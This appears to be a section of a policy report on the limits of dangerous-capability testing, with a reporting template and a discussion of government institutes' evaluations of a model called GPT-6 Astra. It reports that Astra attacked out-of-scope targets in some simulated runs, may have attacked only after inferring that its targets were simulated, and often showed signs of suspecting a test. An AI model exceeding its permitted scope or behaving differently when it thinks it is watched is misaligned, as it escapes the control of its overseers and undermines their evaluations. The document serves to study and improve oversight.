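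To say that a model is below a threshold, in the strictest sense, is to say that no way of using it would bring out the dangerous ability. Let *M* be the set of all possible methods, meaning every combination of prompt, scaffold, budget and further training. Let *p*(*m*) be the model's success rate with method *m*, and let τ be the rate at which it would count as having the ability. The claim is then

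*p*(*m*) < τ for every *m* in *M*.

Testers who try *k* methods and see only failures can use the zero-success bound to put an upper limit on *p* for each of those methods. They learn nothing certain about the rest of *M*. They also can't treat their methods as a random sample of *M*, because they chose the ones they knew about. Even a random sample would only put an upper limit on the share of methods that work, and an attacker needs only one working method.

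*M* is also enormous. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. No real test could try them all, although the number is finite. Scaffolds and fine-tuning data add possibilities without any fixed limit, and people will keep inventing methods after the test ends.

The browser attack that helped place Astra at Critical shows how much the method can matter. OpenAI's experts gave the model no ideas of their own. After 29 hours it produced a working exploit, but the experts later found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official version, so a test that stopped after 40 hours would have produced only the exploit for the weaker version.

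White-box access does not remove the difficulty in practice. In theory, a mathematical proof about the weights might cover every possible input, but nobody knows how to produce one for a frontier model, and it would first need exact definitions of terms such as "hardened target".

Below-threshold determinations still have value. When competent testers try many different ways to elicit a dangerous ability and keep failing, the model is less likely to have it. Regulators likewise approve medicines without proof that no patient will ever react badly. But below-threshold determinations cannot be certain, so wording that implies certainty is unjustified.

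A developer can also replace a claim that testers can't check with a narrower one that they can, given enough time and access. For example, it might claim that nobody using publicly known methods and less than $100,000 of computing could get the model past the threshold within the next six months. Testers could spend at least that much, using the best methods available, and report what happened. The claim would expire after six months and have to be checked again. It would also cover only people who use the model through the company's service, not someone who has stolen the weights.

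### A template for reporting a test

Whatever the question, readers can judge the answer only if they know the conditions of the test. A short report could record them under these headings:

- **Dates:** the first and last day of access, and the date of the report.
- **Version:** an identifier, and how the tested model relates to the released one.
- **Settings:** which safeguards were on, how much the model reasoned, and what instructions it had.
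- **Access depth:** black-box, grey-box or white-box, and whether testers could read the full reasoning.
- **Token budget:** the cap on each attempt, and the number of attempts.
- **Developer-supplied inputs:** prompts, scaffolds, scores and assurances that came from the company.
- **Tests dropped:** what the testers planned but did not finish, and why.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to leave a heading empty. UK AISI, for example, keeps details of its methods confidential to keep people from using them to manipulate the results. In such cases the entry should read "withheld", because a blank entry doesn't show whether the testers are protecting a method or never recorded it.

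UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the template because the institute stated the limitations of its work unusually clearly. The table covers its tests of monitorability and its simulated supply-chain attacks, in which a model may try to plant malicious code in software that other people use. Entries come from OpenAI's system card unless marked otherwise.

| Heading | Simulated attacks | Monitorability |
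|---|---|---|
| Dates | **Blank** | **Blank**; testing time "limited" |
| Version | "Astra"; checkpoint **blank** | "Astra"; checkpoint **blank** |
| Settings | Other models simulated all the tools; classifiers off, according to UK AISI's later post | No written reasoning in the maths test; reasoning effort otherwise **blank** |
| Access depth | Not stated, but testers read raw reasoning | Not stated; raw reasoning in some tests, summaries in others |
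| Token budget | **Blank**; 499 and 500 attempts in one comparison | **Blank**; number of attempts also **blank** |
| Developer-supplied inputs | **Blank**, apart from the model and its reasoning | Reasoning summaries, many of them missing |
| Tests dropped | None reported | Tests with tools; reason not stated outright |
| Limits UK AISI gave | Simulated settings; only a few kinds of misconduct | Possible contamination of the maths test; shallow analysis |

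The unstated token budget hardly affects the maths test, because the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It matters more for the attacks, because a model with a larger budget has more opportunity to give up on the permitted route and look for another. Without the dates, readers cannot judge whether a few more days would have been enough to finish the tests with tools.

The settings matter most for the attack results. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. These rates differ by a factor of 30, so a report that gave only one would mislead its readers. UK AISI also cautioned that Astra might have attacked only when it had worked out that its targets were simulated. UK AISI disclosed the classifier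 setting in its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

OpenAI's summary of Apollo Research's work on Astra, in the same document, fits most of the template into a paragraph. Apollo had three days and used six test environments, with fast access to a "near-final, representative" checkpoint and its visible reasoning for two of those days. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw did not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Readers can see why because the summary gives the time, the version and the settings.

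The date of the report matters because developers revise their accounts. OpenAI changed the Astra system card on 9, 22 and 29 September. The first revision expanded the caveats on its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who relied on the launch-day text had a less cautious version. Testers can protect themselves by publishing their own account on launch day, even if it is only one page.

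A completed template also makes it easier to word a finding. For Astra, a careful version might be: "In simulations with its cyber classifiers off, the model attacked out-of-scope targets in 12% of runs under one set of instructions and 0.4% under another. We do not know how often it would do so on a real network." This wording leaves out thresholds and adherence because the experiment tested neither.

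### What the institutes say their tests do not certify

UK AISI has said since its early months that it has no power to certify models. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes its tests as preliminary and "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety", and says they do not aim to designate any system as "safe". The institute does not guarantee that its feedback to companies is accurate, and it takes no responsibility for their release decisions. It is "not a regulator" and offers a "secondary check". It also said that it could not test every released model, so it chose models partly by the computing power used to train them. The lack of a UK AISI test is therefore not evidence that a model is harmless.

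Later that year, Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, wrote more bluntly in *Our First Year* that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. They added that it could not publish all its results because many contain sensitive material. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a model did well on a test whose results were not published.

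AISI adds narrower disclaimers to individual reports. It noted that the Zero Energy results came from models with their cyber safeguards disabled and did not reflect performance in public deployment.

NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers without mentioning any power to delay a release. Completing CAISI's testing therefore does not give a company a licence.

### Whether checking adherence is their job

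Given these disclaimers, it may seem unfair to criticize government tests for leaving most adherence questions unanswered. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe UK AISI as a security research body and argue that even helping to build an assurance industry would exceed its remit and require a deliberate political decision. Ilott and Leung held the companies "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models. On this view, the tests exist to warn governments about what is coming, and the Astra results did that well without needing to establish whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

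Developers also use the tests to reassure the public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that outside expert analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems" and that such partnerships "strengthen confidence" in their security. It also lists increasing adoption of AI among the results. Most of the article is specific and fair about the flaws the institutes found and the special access they had. But a customer could reasonably conclude from it that two governments had checked the company's safety work as a whole, when they had tested only particular products and safeguards.

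Greg Brockman's remark that the government had asked for no changes to Astra is vaguer still, because it leaves out what the officials examined.

UK AISI's own statements also suggest that its work included checking developers. Its 2024 list of the benefits of independent testing began with verifying companies' claims about capabilities and safety, which it said would support public confidence. The institute also hoped eventually to match each capability threshold with a set of tests and to decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. That would come close to directly checking developers' determinations that their models fall below a threshold.

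UK AISI appears to have taken on checking claims about models, but not checking whether companies follow their own procedures. It is reasonable to criticise the institute for testing a model too shallowly to support or challenge a developer's claim, but not for failing to audit a company's logs, which it has no power to demand. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung reported that the government planned to set out the institute's role in law. Two years later, the institute still could not compel a company to share a model.

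Developers could address the misunderstanding without waiting for legislation. Their testing agreements could require any company that cites a government test to print the limitations the testers stated beside it, as OpenAI did for UK AISI's work in the Astra system card. In a press release or interview, one sentence would be enough, such as "UK AISI tested a pre-release version and did not assess whether we followed our framework."

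Someone else would have to check the procedures. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could help write the requirements for private assurance firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that accredits testing and inspection companies, could certify firms that meet them. Their suggestion mainly concerns evaluations of models for critical infrastructure, but the same arrangement could cover firms that inspect test logs, weight identifiers and records of internal use. The developer would probably pay for the inspection, which would give the firm a reason to be lenient, so the accreditation body would need the power to withdraw a certificate from a firm that overlooked an obvious breach.
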